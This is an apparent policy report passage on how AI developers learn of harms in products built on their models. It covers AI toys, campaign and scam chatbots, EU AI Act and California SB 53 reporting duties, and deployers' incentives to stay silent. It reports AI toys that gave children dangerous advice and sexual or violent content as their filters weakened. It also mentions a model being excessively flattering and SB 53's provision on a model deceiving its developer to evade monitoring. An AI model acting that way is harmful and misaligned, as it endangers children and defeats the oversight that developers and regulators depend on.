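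The bunny was one of seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests. Another, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, which makes the problem easy to miss in a quick test before launch. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that should have prevented it. A language model's developer might never receive those photos, and its logs of the pet's conversations could look normal.

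### The shops heard first

In November 2026, NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat whose maker promised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. After NBC contacted the shops that sold it, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Amazon was still selling it when that article appeared on November 17.

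On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that its sellers had to comply with the law. By December 2, it was removing AI toys from brands it hadn't approved. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that brands must now offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parents' consent where required and let parents control the child's activity and data.

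eBay hadn't followed Amazon by December 3, and Walmart said it already blocked AI toys that didn't meet its certification requirements. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, lists eight brands that Amazon removed, according to the campaign group Fairplay. They include Miko, although PIRG had noted improvements in its Miko 3 robot. California and New York have meanwhile passed temporary bans on many of these toys, which take effect in early 2027.

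Amazon is requiring advance approval for AI toys, a kind of check that OpenAI dropped for ordinary apps. Amazon will know which AI toys it sells, and it can reject a brand before selling any of its toys. But the conditions Constantin lists don't require a brand to tell Amazon which model it uses, or to tell the model's developer when a toy gives a dangerous answer. Fairplay complains that the approval process is unclear, so Amazon may ask for more than it has announced.

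A shop can stop selling a toy but can't do much about the ones it has already sold, so the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had bought them and offer refunds. The toymaker can change a toy after it is sold because the toy's answers come over the internet. The model's developer can too, if the toy uses its API. OpenAI, for example, could block the toymaker's account or improve the model overnight. Telling the developer as well as the shop would therefore help children who already own a toy.

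### A campaign chatbot in 2024

The press had already alerted OpenAI to a harmful product in January 2024. Dean Phillips, a congressman, was running against President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political group supporting Phillips hired Delphi, a start-up that makes chatbots imitating real people. Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, which imitated Phillips and let voters ask it questions.

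The Washington Post reported on the group and its bot, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within about two days (Dwoskin, 2024, *OpenAI suspends bot developer for presidential hopeful Dean Phillips*). OpenAI's rules at the time banned political campaigning and the impersonation of people without their consent. Delphi then took the bot down.

Dean.Bot carried a notice explaining that it wasn't really Phillips, so a voter who read the notice may not have been deceived. The harm was a breach of the rules and a risk to the election rather than an injury, which made it unusually easy to confirm. A reporter could open the website, and OpenAI could see that the bot was campaigning without knowing what it had told anyone.

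OpenAI might have noticed earlier if a classifier had checked for instructions telling the model to speak as a candidate. The old application review could also have helped, but only if Delphi had mentioned the campaign. Because Delphi made imitations of many people, it could have described its business truthfully without naming Phillips.

### Two products that developers found themselves

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. Its maker, Latitude, had used OpenAI's GPT-3 since the summer of 2020. In spring 2021, OpenAI learned from a new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children. Simonite (2021) describes the case in Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*.

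OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately but didn't suspend it, and in late April Latitude introduced a filter. Players complained that the filter was so crude it flagged mentions of an "8-year-old laptop". They were even angrier to learn that staff might read the private stories it flagged. Most players had done nothing wrong, but many people write things in a private game that they would never show anyone.

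The feedback channel worked in that OpenAI saw a serious problem in its traffic and got Latitude to respond. But players lost privacy and faced false alarms, and they were angry mainly at Latitude, whose name was on the game. A deployer with that experience has good reason to want less monitoring next time. OpenAI's system also arrived late, so players could have been writing such stories for nine months before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

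Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram that was designed to help romance scammers, who pretend to fall in love with their victims and then ask for money. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. Its operator advertised Claude as the bot's "high EQ model", good at writing emotionally intelligent messages. The bot could help scammers with poor English sound warm and fluent. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

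Probably nobody outside Anthropic would have reported this bot to the company. Its users were scammers, and its operator was selling to them. The victims didn't know that a bot had helped write the affectionate messages they received, let alone which model it used. A bank, Telegram or another scammer's victim might have noticed the fraud, but would have had to find the bot's advertisement to learn that it used Claude. Monitoring by the developer is most useful in cases like this, because everyone else who knows about the product wants to keep it running.

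Anthropic's account doesn't show how long the bot had been using Claude, or how many people had lost money, before the ban. The operator could switch to another developer's model, so one reason to publish such reports is that other developers can look for the same bot in their own traffic.

### How the cases compare

| Product | First to notice, as far as is known | How the developer heard | Known delay | Response | What might have caught it earlier |
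|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021: sexual stories about children | OpenAI | Its own monitoring | Up to nine months after the game adopted GPT-3 | Told Latitude to act; Latitude added a filter | Earlier monitoring, or a report from Latitude |
| Dean.Bot, 2024: imitation of a candidate | The Washington Post | The newspaper | About two days after the story | Suspended Delphi | A question about the product's purpose |
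| Telegram bot, 2025: help for romance scams | Anthropic | Its own investigation | Not public | Banned the accounts | Possibly a report from Telegram or another developer |
| Kumma, 2025: sexual talk and dangerous advice | PIRG | PIRG's report | About one day after publication | Suspended FoloToy | Tests by FoloToy; monitoring, for the sexual talk |
| Alilo bunny, 2025 and 2026: the same | PIRG | PIRG's report and reporters' questions | Under a month between the report and an inquiry by OpenAI | OpenAI investigated whether the toy used its API | Tests by Alilo; a list of children's products |
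| Contixo cat, 2026: graphic violence | NBC News | Not public | Not public | Shops removed the cat | Tests by Contixo or the shops |

Outsiders found four of the six problems, and the developer found the other two. None of the six is known to have involved a deployer telling the developer first, a parent complaining, or a user filling in one of the public forms. FoloToy, Alilo and Contixo all had customers before the testers came, and some of those customers may well have complained to the companies, but any such complaints were not made public.

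The two problems that developers discovered on their own involved fraud and sexual material about children, which are forbidden almost everywhere and which developers build classifiers to detect. The outside testers found answers that were wrong for the particular product, such as a toy bear for small children saying where to find knives. Recognising that kind of harm requires knowing what the product is, and a tester holding the bear knows this better than a developer reading its text.

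The developers' known responses were aimed mostly at the deployer. OpenAI suspended two companies and pressed a third, and Anthropic banned accounts. That makes sense for a scam bot, where the operator was the problem, but less so for Kumma, because GPT-4o produced the answers and could equally well produce them in another toy. OpenAI may have used the reports to improve later models without announcing it. But a developer that treats every case as a customer's breach of policy has no obvious reason to check whether its other customers have the same problem.

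Publicity may also have sped up the two suspensions. OpenAI acted within a day or two when reporters were asking questions. When the CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form, only one of its 20 reports got a reply, which took a week. This is limited evidence, and a suspension is different from a reply to a user. Still, a parent who found the same answers in Kumma before November 2025 would probably have waited longer than PIRG did.

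### Why public cases are a poor sample

The press and consumer groups brought two-thirds of these six cases to light, but that share can't be generalized to all harm, because the cases available for study differ systematically from the rest (a selection effect). When a newspaper finds a harmful product, it publishes a story, which makes the case public. When a deployer privately emails the developer and the two companies fix the problem, nobody else may ever find out. Harm that nobody notices can't be counted at all.

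An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose third-party products cause 1,000 harms in a year.

| How the harm comes to light | Harms | Harms that become public |
|---|---:|---:|
| The press or an outside tester finds it | 20 | 20 |
| Somebody reports it privately to the developer | 100 | 2 |
| The developer's own monitoring finds it | 100 | 5 |
| Nobody notices it | 780 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 27 |

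The press and outside testers account for 20 of the 27 public cases, or 74%, but they found only 9% of the 220 harms that anyone noticed and 2% of all the harms. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that private reports hardly ever work, although in this example private reports brought in five times as many cases as the press did. With different numbers, private reports really could be rare, and the public cases can't show which is true.

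They also overrepresent products that are easy to test. A reporter can buy a toy for $99, talk to it for an afternoon and publish a recording that alarms parents. Testing the medication app would take a clinician's account, a pharmacist and many invented patients, and the finding, such as a dose too high for someone with bad kidneys, would make a less striking story. The outside testers' cases in the table include four toys or chatbots and no health products, which reflects how testers work more than where people get hurt.

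Even among toys, the testers have examined very few. PIRG tried four for its November 2025 report and seven for its 2026 report. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon gave more than 2,000 results in March 2026, according to a letter from two senators to the Federal Trade Commission (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Many of those results are probably duplicates or unrelated to chatbots, and the coalition counted just over 50 AI toys when it searched Amazon's US site. But Murray and colleagues note that more than 1,500 companies in China were making AI toys by 2025.

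*Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children. That figure depends on what the testers asked. A child who mostly wants stories about dinosaurs would hear far fewer unsuitable answers, and one who talks to a toy for two hours might hear more, because the filters weaken in long conversations.

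### Data that would correct the picture

Developers could correct part of the bias with records they already have. For each confirmed problem in a third-party product, a developer could note when the first harmful exchange took place, when and how it learned of the problem, and what it did in response. It could publish yearly totals without naming deployers, which would show whether private reports outnumber press stories. The dates would also show the full delay from the first harmful exchange, whereas for Kumma and Dean.Bot the delay is known only from publication.

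Such figures would be hard to interpret unless readers knew how many products there are. Ten problems among 50 medical apps would be alarming, while ten among 50,000 would mean either that the apps are very safe or that hardly anyone is reporting problems. The developer would also have to publish a rough count of its deployers by type of product, and most developers don't ask enough at sign-up to produce one.

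Deployers also hold some of the evidence. According to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, two US senators asked toy companies about their safeguards after PIRG's first reports, and more than 100 experts and organisations urged the companies to publish their answers. The experts also wanted to see how the companies test their toys. If FoloToy published its test questions and how often its toys answered badly, OpenAI could compare the results with those from other toys that use the same model.

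None of this would reveal harm that nobody has noticed. Finding that harm requires testing products that aren't under suspicion. A developer could choose 200 of its deployers' products at random and pay independent experts to test them. If 10 failed, the true share of faulty products would probably be between about 3% and 9%. PIRG's results can't support an estimate like this because PIRG didn't choose its toys at random.

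A method that takes less work comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose outside testers have found 40 faulty products, a developer's monitoring has independently found 30, and 6 products are on both lists. The testers have then found 6 of the developer's 30, or a fifth. If they have also found a fifth of all faulty products, there are about 40 × 5 = 200 in total. The two lists together contain 64, so about 136 would still be undiscovered.

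The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a product more likely to be on the other. But a classifier would flag a toy that talks about sex, and a journalist would also write about it. Products like this would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The medication app would be unlikely to appear on either list, because a classifier wouldn't flag its wrong dose and the error isn't an obvious story. Clinics might have records of the patients who were hurt, so an estimate for medical products would also need their reports.

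## Who must report a serious incident, and to whom

As far as anyone knows, the first warning didn't come from a deployer in any of the six public cases since 2021. Standard contracts don't require deployers to send one, but a law could. The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so. Once its rules on high-risk products apply, a professional user such as a clinic will have to tell the app company about a serious injury, and the app company will usually have to tell a national authority. Developers of the most capable models already have to tell the European Commission about serious incidents, but no article of the Act requires the app company to tell the developer. The laws of California and New York cover only much rarer events.

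### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's reporting duties concern a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
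- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The word "indirectly" matters for products that advise people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image, so that a doctor chooses the wrong treatment. An error counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening condition or a longer stay in hospital, so the harm to the morphine patient in intensive care would qualify.

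The draft excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected error. If the doctor typed the kidney figure into the wrong box, the app company could argue that there was no serious incident, though typing mistakes are to be expected. The draft also interprets the part about fundamental rights as covering only significant interference on a large scale. That would include a hiring tool that screens out applicants of one ethnicity, but probably not a single unfair rejection.

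A near miss, in which a dangerous error hurts nobody, isn't a serious incident under this definition. The Kumma teddy bear told testers where to find knives, but no child is known to have been hurt, so FoloToy would not have had to report it.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report any "critical safety incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). An incident qualifies if someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury; if a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm; if the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury; or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

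Deception is the only type of incident that SB 53 counts without any harm, so the law covers one kind of near miss. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as roughly a risk that one event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The event must also involve something like help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The same dosing error probably wouldn't meet this definition even if it injured 60 patients.

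New York's RAISE Act originally used its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition.

| Law | Who has to report | Does it cover near misses? | Does it cover ordinary harm in a third-party product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | The company that offers the product | No, though professional users must also report risks | Yes, if the harm is serious |
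| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model's developer | No | Yes, if the harm is serious and the developer hears of it |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | Only certain deception by a model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model's developer | The same as California | No |

### What the clinic has to tell the app company

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use a high-risk AI product in their work. Most chatbots are not high-risk, because the category covers only certain regulated product types, such as medical devices (Annex I), and products with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III).

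A clinic that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the company that provides the app, and then the importer or distributor and the authority that supervises the market. If the clinic can't reach the app company, the reporting rules for app companies apply to the clinic instead.

A separate duty in the same article covers some of the near misses that the incident reporting rule leaves out. Suppose a pharmacist catches three wrong doses before any patient takes them. The clinic hasn't had a serious incident, but it has good reason to think that the app is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. It must then stop using the app and, without undue delay, warn the authority and either the app company or the distributor. This is a sensible precaution, but a clinic that relies on the app may be slow to conclude that it is dangerous.

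The clinic must also keep the product's automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them, so they should outlast the developer's logs, which are usually kept for 30 days. But the clinic doesn't have to send its logs or its report to the developer, whose name it may not know.

### What the app company has to tell an authority

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the app company to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as the company establishes that its product was probably the cause. The company must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 if somebody died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation that harms people's collective interests across several countries. The company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

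The company must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, it may not change the product in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. According to the European Commission's draft, such changes could include updating software, changing settings or modifying log files.

This rule is harder to follow when another company runs the model. The app company can leave its own code and drug table unchanged, but it usually can't stop the developer from updating or retiring the model during the investigation. The developer may do so without knowing that the model is evidence, because nobody is required to tell it.

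The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. This could eventually help the developer. If the same model gives bad answers in three apps in three countries, the Commission will have all three reports, while each national authority will have only one. The draft guidance describes the system as an early warning of harmful patterns, and a fault in a shared model is one such pattern.

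The Commission can connect incidents involving the same model only if the reports identify the model. Sidhu and colleagues say that the Commission's approach concentrates on identifying the product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software versions. The OECD's reporting framework also covers whether several interacting systems were involved. A company could describe its app exactly without telling the Commission which model it uses. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether harm from one model in many separate products counts as one incident or many.

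*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sends most serious incident reports straight to the AI Office when one company or corporate group makes both the model and the product. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. If a small company sold a similar tool built on the same model, it would report to a national authority, so the developer is best informed about the products it already runs.

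### Nobody has to tell the developer

Several other articles govern relations between companies in the supply chain, but none of them fills the gap.

Article 53 requires developers to give documentation about a model to companies that plan to build on it. This should help the medication company understand what the model can and can't do, but the article doesn't require the company to tell the developer when the model doesn't behave as documented.

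Article 25 requires the company behind a high-risk product to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help it needs to obey the Act. The European Union's amendments added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The agreement has to help the company behind the product comply, so it mainly requires the developer to supply information. It could also require that company to report injuries to the developer, but it doesn't have to.

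Under Article 20, an app company that discovers that its own product is dangerous or breaks the rules must correct it and inform its distributors, its professional users and the authorities. The article doesn't require the company to inform the supplier of a faulty part, although many other products may contain the same part.

The developer may still learn of the incident indirectly. An app company that has to investigate an overdose will probably want to know why the model ignored the kidney result, and may need the developer's help to find out. But it could ask without mentioning a patient. It could also switch to another model without asking, check that the new model's doses are right, and report the problem as solved.

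Leaving this to the companies works well if the fault is in the app. The app company chose the model, knows what it is for and is responsible for the product, so the regulator can deal with one company instead of five. But if the fault is in the model, the regulator will have supervised the repair of only one product, while other products continue to use the same model.

### What the developer has to tell the AI Office

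Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents themselves. The Act presumes this risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which includes the leading models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers of smaller models have no such duty, so an app that runs on one falls outside this rule.

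The developer must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It must report to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports and said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

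This duty is wider than the app company's in one respect, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk products and Article 55 has no such limit in its wording. If a companion app that isn't high-risk encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide, the app company wouldn't have to report this under Article 73. But the developer of the underlying model would have a strong reason to treat the case as reportable if it learned that the model had contributed.

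The weakness in this rule is that it depends on the developer learning of the harm. The Act makes the developer responsible for reporting harm in products that other companies run, but doesn't require those companies to tell the developer about it. The phrase "keep track of" suggests that the developer can't simply wait to be told. The Act leaves the question of how hard it must look to a separate document.

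### How hard the developer has to look

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments. Developers may rely on such a code to show that they comply with Article 55, according to the text of the article on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. However, the European Union's 2026 amendments describe such codes as having limited legal effect and creating no presumption that signatories comply with the law.

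Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, signatories must monitor outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give downstream developers, users and other third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. This is the nearest EU rules come to a feedback channel from deployers to developers, but the commitment can't require deployers that haven't signed the Code to use these channels.

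A signatory that reports an incident must describe the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and any corrective action. Much of this information would not be in the developer's own logs.

The Code's deadlines closely follow those for app companies:

| What happened | Developer's first report under the Code | App company's report under Article 73 |
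|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years.

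The developer's reporting period starts when it learns that its model was involved. Suppose the medication company investigates an overdose in January, but the developer first learns of its model's involvement from a newspaper article in September. It can report within 15 days of the article and still meet its deadline, months after the injury. A strict deadline speeds up reporting only after the developer knows its model was involved.

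The Code also calls for post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a model behaves after release. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, offering anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties, talking to affected groups, and checking public forums and social media. If a signatory builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model's behaviour in those products. For other companies' products, the signatory can choose among the suggested methods. The monitoring is meant to detect systemic risks, so a developer could check thoroughly whether its model helps with biological weapons without ever checking whether it gives wrong medication doses.

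OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but it doesn't appear to have penalised a developer for an unreported incident. Four months is a short time for an investigation. A failure to report harm in another company's product would also be hard to prove, because the Commission would have to find the harm and then show that the developer knew or should have known about it.

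### Complaints about the developer

The Act gives app companies one formal way to complain about a model's developer. Under Article 89, a company that has built a product on a general-purpose model can take its complaint to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began.

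The complaint has to allege that the developer broke its own duties under Articles 53 to 55, for example by not supplying documentation or not reporting serious incidents. The app company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons, preferably with evidence. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but they aren't anonymous.

A wrong dose doesn't by itself show that the developer broke any of these rules. The medication company would have a better case if the developer had withheld required documentation. Even then, the company would be accusing a supplier it may depend on, when it only wanted an engineer to examine the answer. A message to the developer's support desk would be quicker and friendlier, but the developer wouldn't have to act on it.

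Staff at either company can also report possible violations anonymously through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which is open to people professionally connected to a provider or professional user. Such a report could expose a company that hides injuries, but it too goes to the Commission and not to the developer's engineers.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Much of this system doesn't apply yet. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The EU delayed these rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready.

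| Duty | Who informs whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53: documentation | Developer informs app companies | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Article 55: serious incidents | Developer of a systemic-risk model informs the AI Office | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
| Article 89: complaints | App company informs the Commission | Since August 2, 2026 |
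| Article 73: serious incidents | App company informs an authority | On paper, since August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 20, 25 and 26 | App companies, suppliers and professional users inform one another and the authorities | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2, 2028 for Annex I products |

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. The amendments didn't change that date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk products, and the provisions that define those products now start in 2027 and 2028, so it seems no app company has to report anything under it today.

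If a company puts a high-risk product on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once the company significantly changes its design. A medication app on sale in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the duties in 2028 if its design stayed the same. But most apps change constantly, and many switch to a newer model within a year, so it will likely be important whether a new model in an otherwise identical app counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

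The AI Act already requires the developer to report a serious incident, but the reporting duties of the clinic and the app company, which would notice the harm, are not yet in force. The AI Office can fine the developer for failing to report an injury that the Act does not require the other two to disclose.

### The wrong dose in Lyon and in Sacramento

Suppose the clinic is in Lyon, the app went on sale after August 2028, and all the EU rules apply. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment normally counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes the app high-risk under Annex I.

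1. The doctor realises that the dose was wrong. The clinic must immediately tell the app company, and then the distributor, if there is one, and the authority.
2. The app company starts to prepare a report under Article 73 and finds that it doesn't have to send one. For medical devices, that article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has its own reporting system.
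3. The company instead reports the injury to the national authority for medical devices, usually within 10 or 15 days. EU device law is stricter in one way, since it also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm.
4. The device authority supervises the company's investigation. It may ask about the model, but it is mainly interested in whether the app is safe now.
5. Nobody has to tell the model's developer. If the developer hears about the injury anyway, it has to consider a report to the AI Office.

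The law therefore guarantees only a report to the device authority. The AI Act requires national authorities to alert the Commission to incidents under the Act, but it isn't clear that a report under device law would trigger that requirement. The AI Office, which supervises the developer, might not learn of the overdose unless the developer reports it, and the developer might find out only from a journalist.

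The patient's family may not hear that AI was involved either. Article 26 requires professional users to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, which do not cover medical devices as such.

If the company successfully argued that its app was a reference tool and not a medical device, it would probably have even less to report for the same harm to the patient. Dosing advice isn't among the uses listed in Annex III, so the app might not be high-risk.

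If a hiring tool rejected every applicant from one ethnic group, the employer would have to tell the tool's maker, the maker would have to tell a national authority, and the authority would have to tell the Commission. In this case, the Commission's AI Office could question the foundation model's developer. Again, the toolmaker would not have to contact the developer.

If the clinic were in Sacramento, SB 53 would not require it or the app company to report anything, because neither develops frontier models. The model's developer must report critical safety incidents, but one overdose does not qualify, so the developer would not have to report it even if it had the full medical file. If federal medical device rules cover the app, they might require a report to the app's maker or the federal regulator.

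The Californian system requires faster reporting for the events it does cover. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a criminal used a coding product built on a frontier model to attack several hospitals, and more than 50 patients died. The model's developer might well have to report the attack, but the coding company, which could see what its customer had done, would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the developer.

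### What developers disclose by choice

Developers can voluntarily tell the public or each other about incidents. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed eight companies in late 2025, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By then, the reporting duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act had applied for several months. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, including some specifically for AI safety incidents.

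OpenAI also said that once it knows about a problem, it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI can respond in these ways only if someone there recognises that the fault is in the model.

Chinese rules, which apply to three of the companies in the review, require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for controlling information rather than catching safety failures, so it would also be poorly suited to reporting a wrong dose.

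Most of what Western developers publish is about misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have issued reports on scammers, hackers and state-backed propagandists who tried to use their models. These reports can reveal harm in third-party products, as Anthropic's did with a romance-scam bot on Telegram, but they seldom cover legitimate products that gave bad answers.

Developers also share some information privately with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, typically biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It would cover a jailbreak that reveals how to make a pathogen, but probably not a model that overlooks kidney disease. The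 Future of Life Institute found few details about how the agreement works.

Developers' safety policies contain little about tracing harm to products further down the chain. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published frameworks of 11 companies. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, but only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly mentioned what the researchers call downstream attribution. Nvidia's method is watermarks that show which model produced an output, while Microsoft offers customers tools to monitor their own applications. Either could help to establish whose model was involved, but somebody would still have to notice the harm and report it. The comparison covers only published frameworks, so it may miss what the companies do in private.

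Two agreements from autumn 2026 add some outside pressure. Under the White House Accord of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. An auditor could ask how a developer handles reports about other companies' products, but these steps don't require deployers to send any. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. One developer could use such an alert to warn another about a flaw, but only if a deployer, a clinic or a reporter has told the first developer about it.

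## Why deployers may stay silent and developers may prefer not to know

The medication company may well hear about the overdose, for example if the clinic complains. It usually doesn't have to tell the model's developer, but it can choose to. Its managers will weigh the risks of reporting against the benefits to the company. The developer has a similar choice about how hard to look for such reports.

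### The deployer's case for silence

A cautious manager at the app company might reason like this:

1. If we report the wrong dose, the developer may suspend our access to the model.
2. For the report to be useful, we would have to reveal how our product works.
3. The family's lawyers could get hold of the report and use it against us.
4. If the developer improves the model, our competitors will benefit as much as we do.
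5. If we keep quiet, we lose nothing.

A suspension could close the company if its app works with only one model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a day of PIRG's report on the Kumma bear, but in 2021 it gave the maker of AI Dungeon a chance to fix its game. Neither company is known to have come forward on its own, so these cases don't show how OpenAI would treat one that did. The risk is probably greatest when a product breaks the developer's rules. The medication company has less to fear, because a doctor asked an honest question and made the final decision.

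If the app uses the developer's own API, a report would reveal few new trade secrets, because the developer already receives the system prompt and the drug table page that its engineers would need. A report would reveal more if the app runs through a cloud host or under zero data retention. Even with a confidentiality clause, the company might hesitate to explain its product to a supplier that sells its own medical assistant.

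The manager is right to worry about lawsuits. An email about the dangerous dose shows when the app company knew about it, and if a second patient is injured a month later, the family's lawyer will ask what the company did in the meantime. But staying silent doesn't remove the other evidence, since the clinic has its records and the company may have stored the exchange. A report can also help the company by showing that it acted quickly. If the model was at fault, the company may want the developer to share the cost, and that claim will be harder to justify once the developer has deleted its log.

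The app company would benefit from a better model, and might learn from the developer that the fault was in its own software. But it would bear all the risk of reporting, while its competitors would share the benefit.

### When silence pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting brings a company $30,000 of benefit but carries a 5% risk of losing $2 million through a suspension or a lawsuit. The expected loss is $100,000, so reporting costs the company $70,000 on balance. If a law required the report, with a $500,000 penalty for silence and a 20% chance that the authorities find out, silence would have an expected cost of $100,000, which is $30,000 more than the cost of reporting.

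| | No duty to report | Duty to report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Report | −$70,000 | −$70,000 |
| Stay silent | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Better choice for the company | Silence, by $70,000 | Reporting, by $30,000 |

The duty makes reporting the better choice only if enforcement is strong enough. With the same penalty, the chance of detection must be above 14%. At a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $700,000. Making reports safer would also work. If the developer's conduct convinced deployers that reporting carried only a 1% risk of a $2 million loss, they would expect a net gain of $10,000 from reporting, even without a penalty.

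Silence looks much worse when other companies' interests are counted. If 40 other medical apps use the same model and each would gain $30,000 from a correction, one report would bring the 41 companies a total of $1.23 million, but the company sending it would still lose $70,000.

The sum also leaves out the financial risk that silence often carries even when there is no duty to report. If the same fault might injure another patient, a company that knew about it and did nothing could lose far more than $2 million. But the company can avoid much of that risk by quietly fixing its own app. Deployers are therefore most tempted to stay silent when they can protect their own users without the developer's help.

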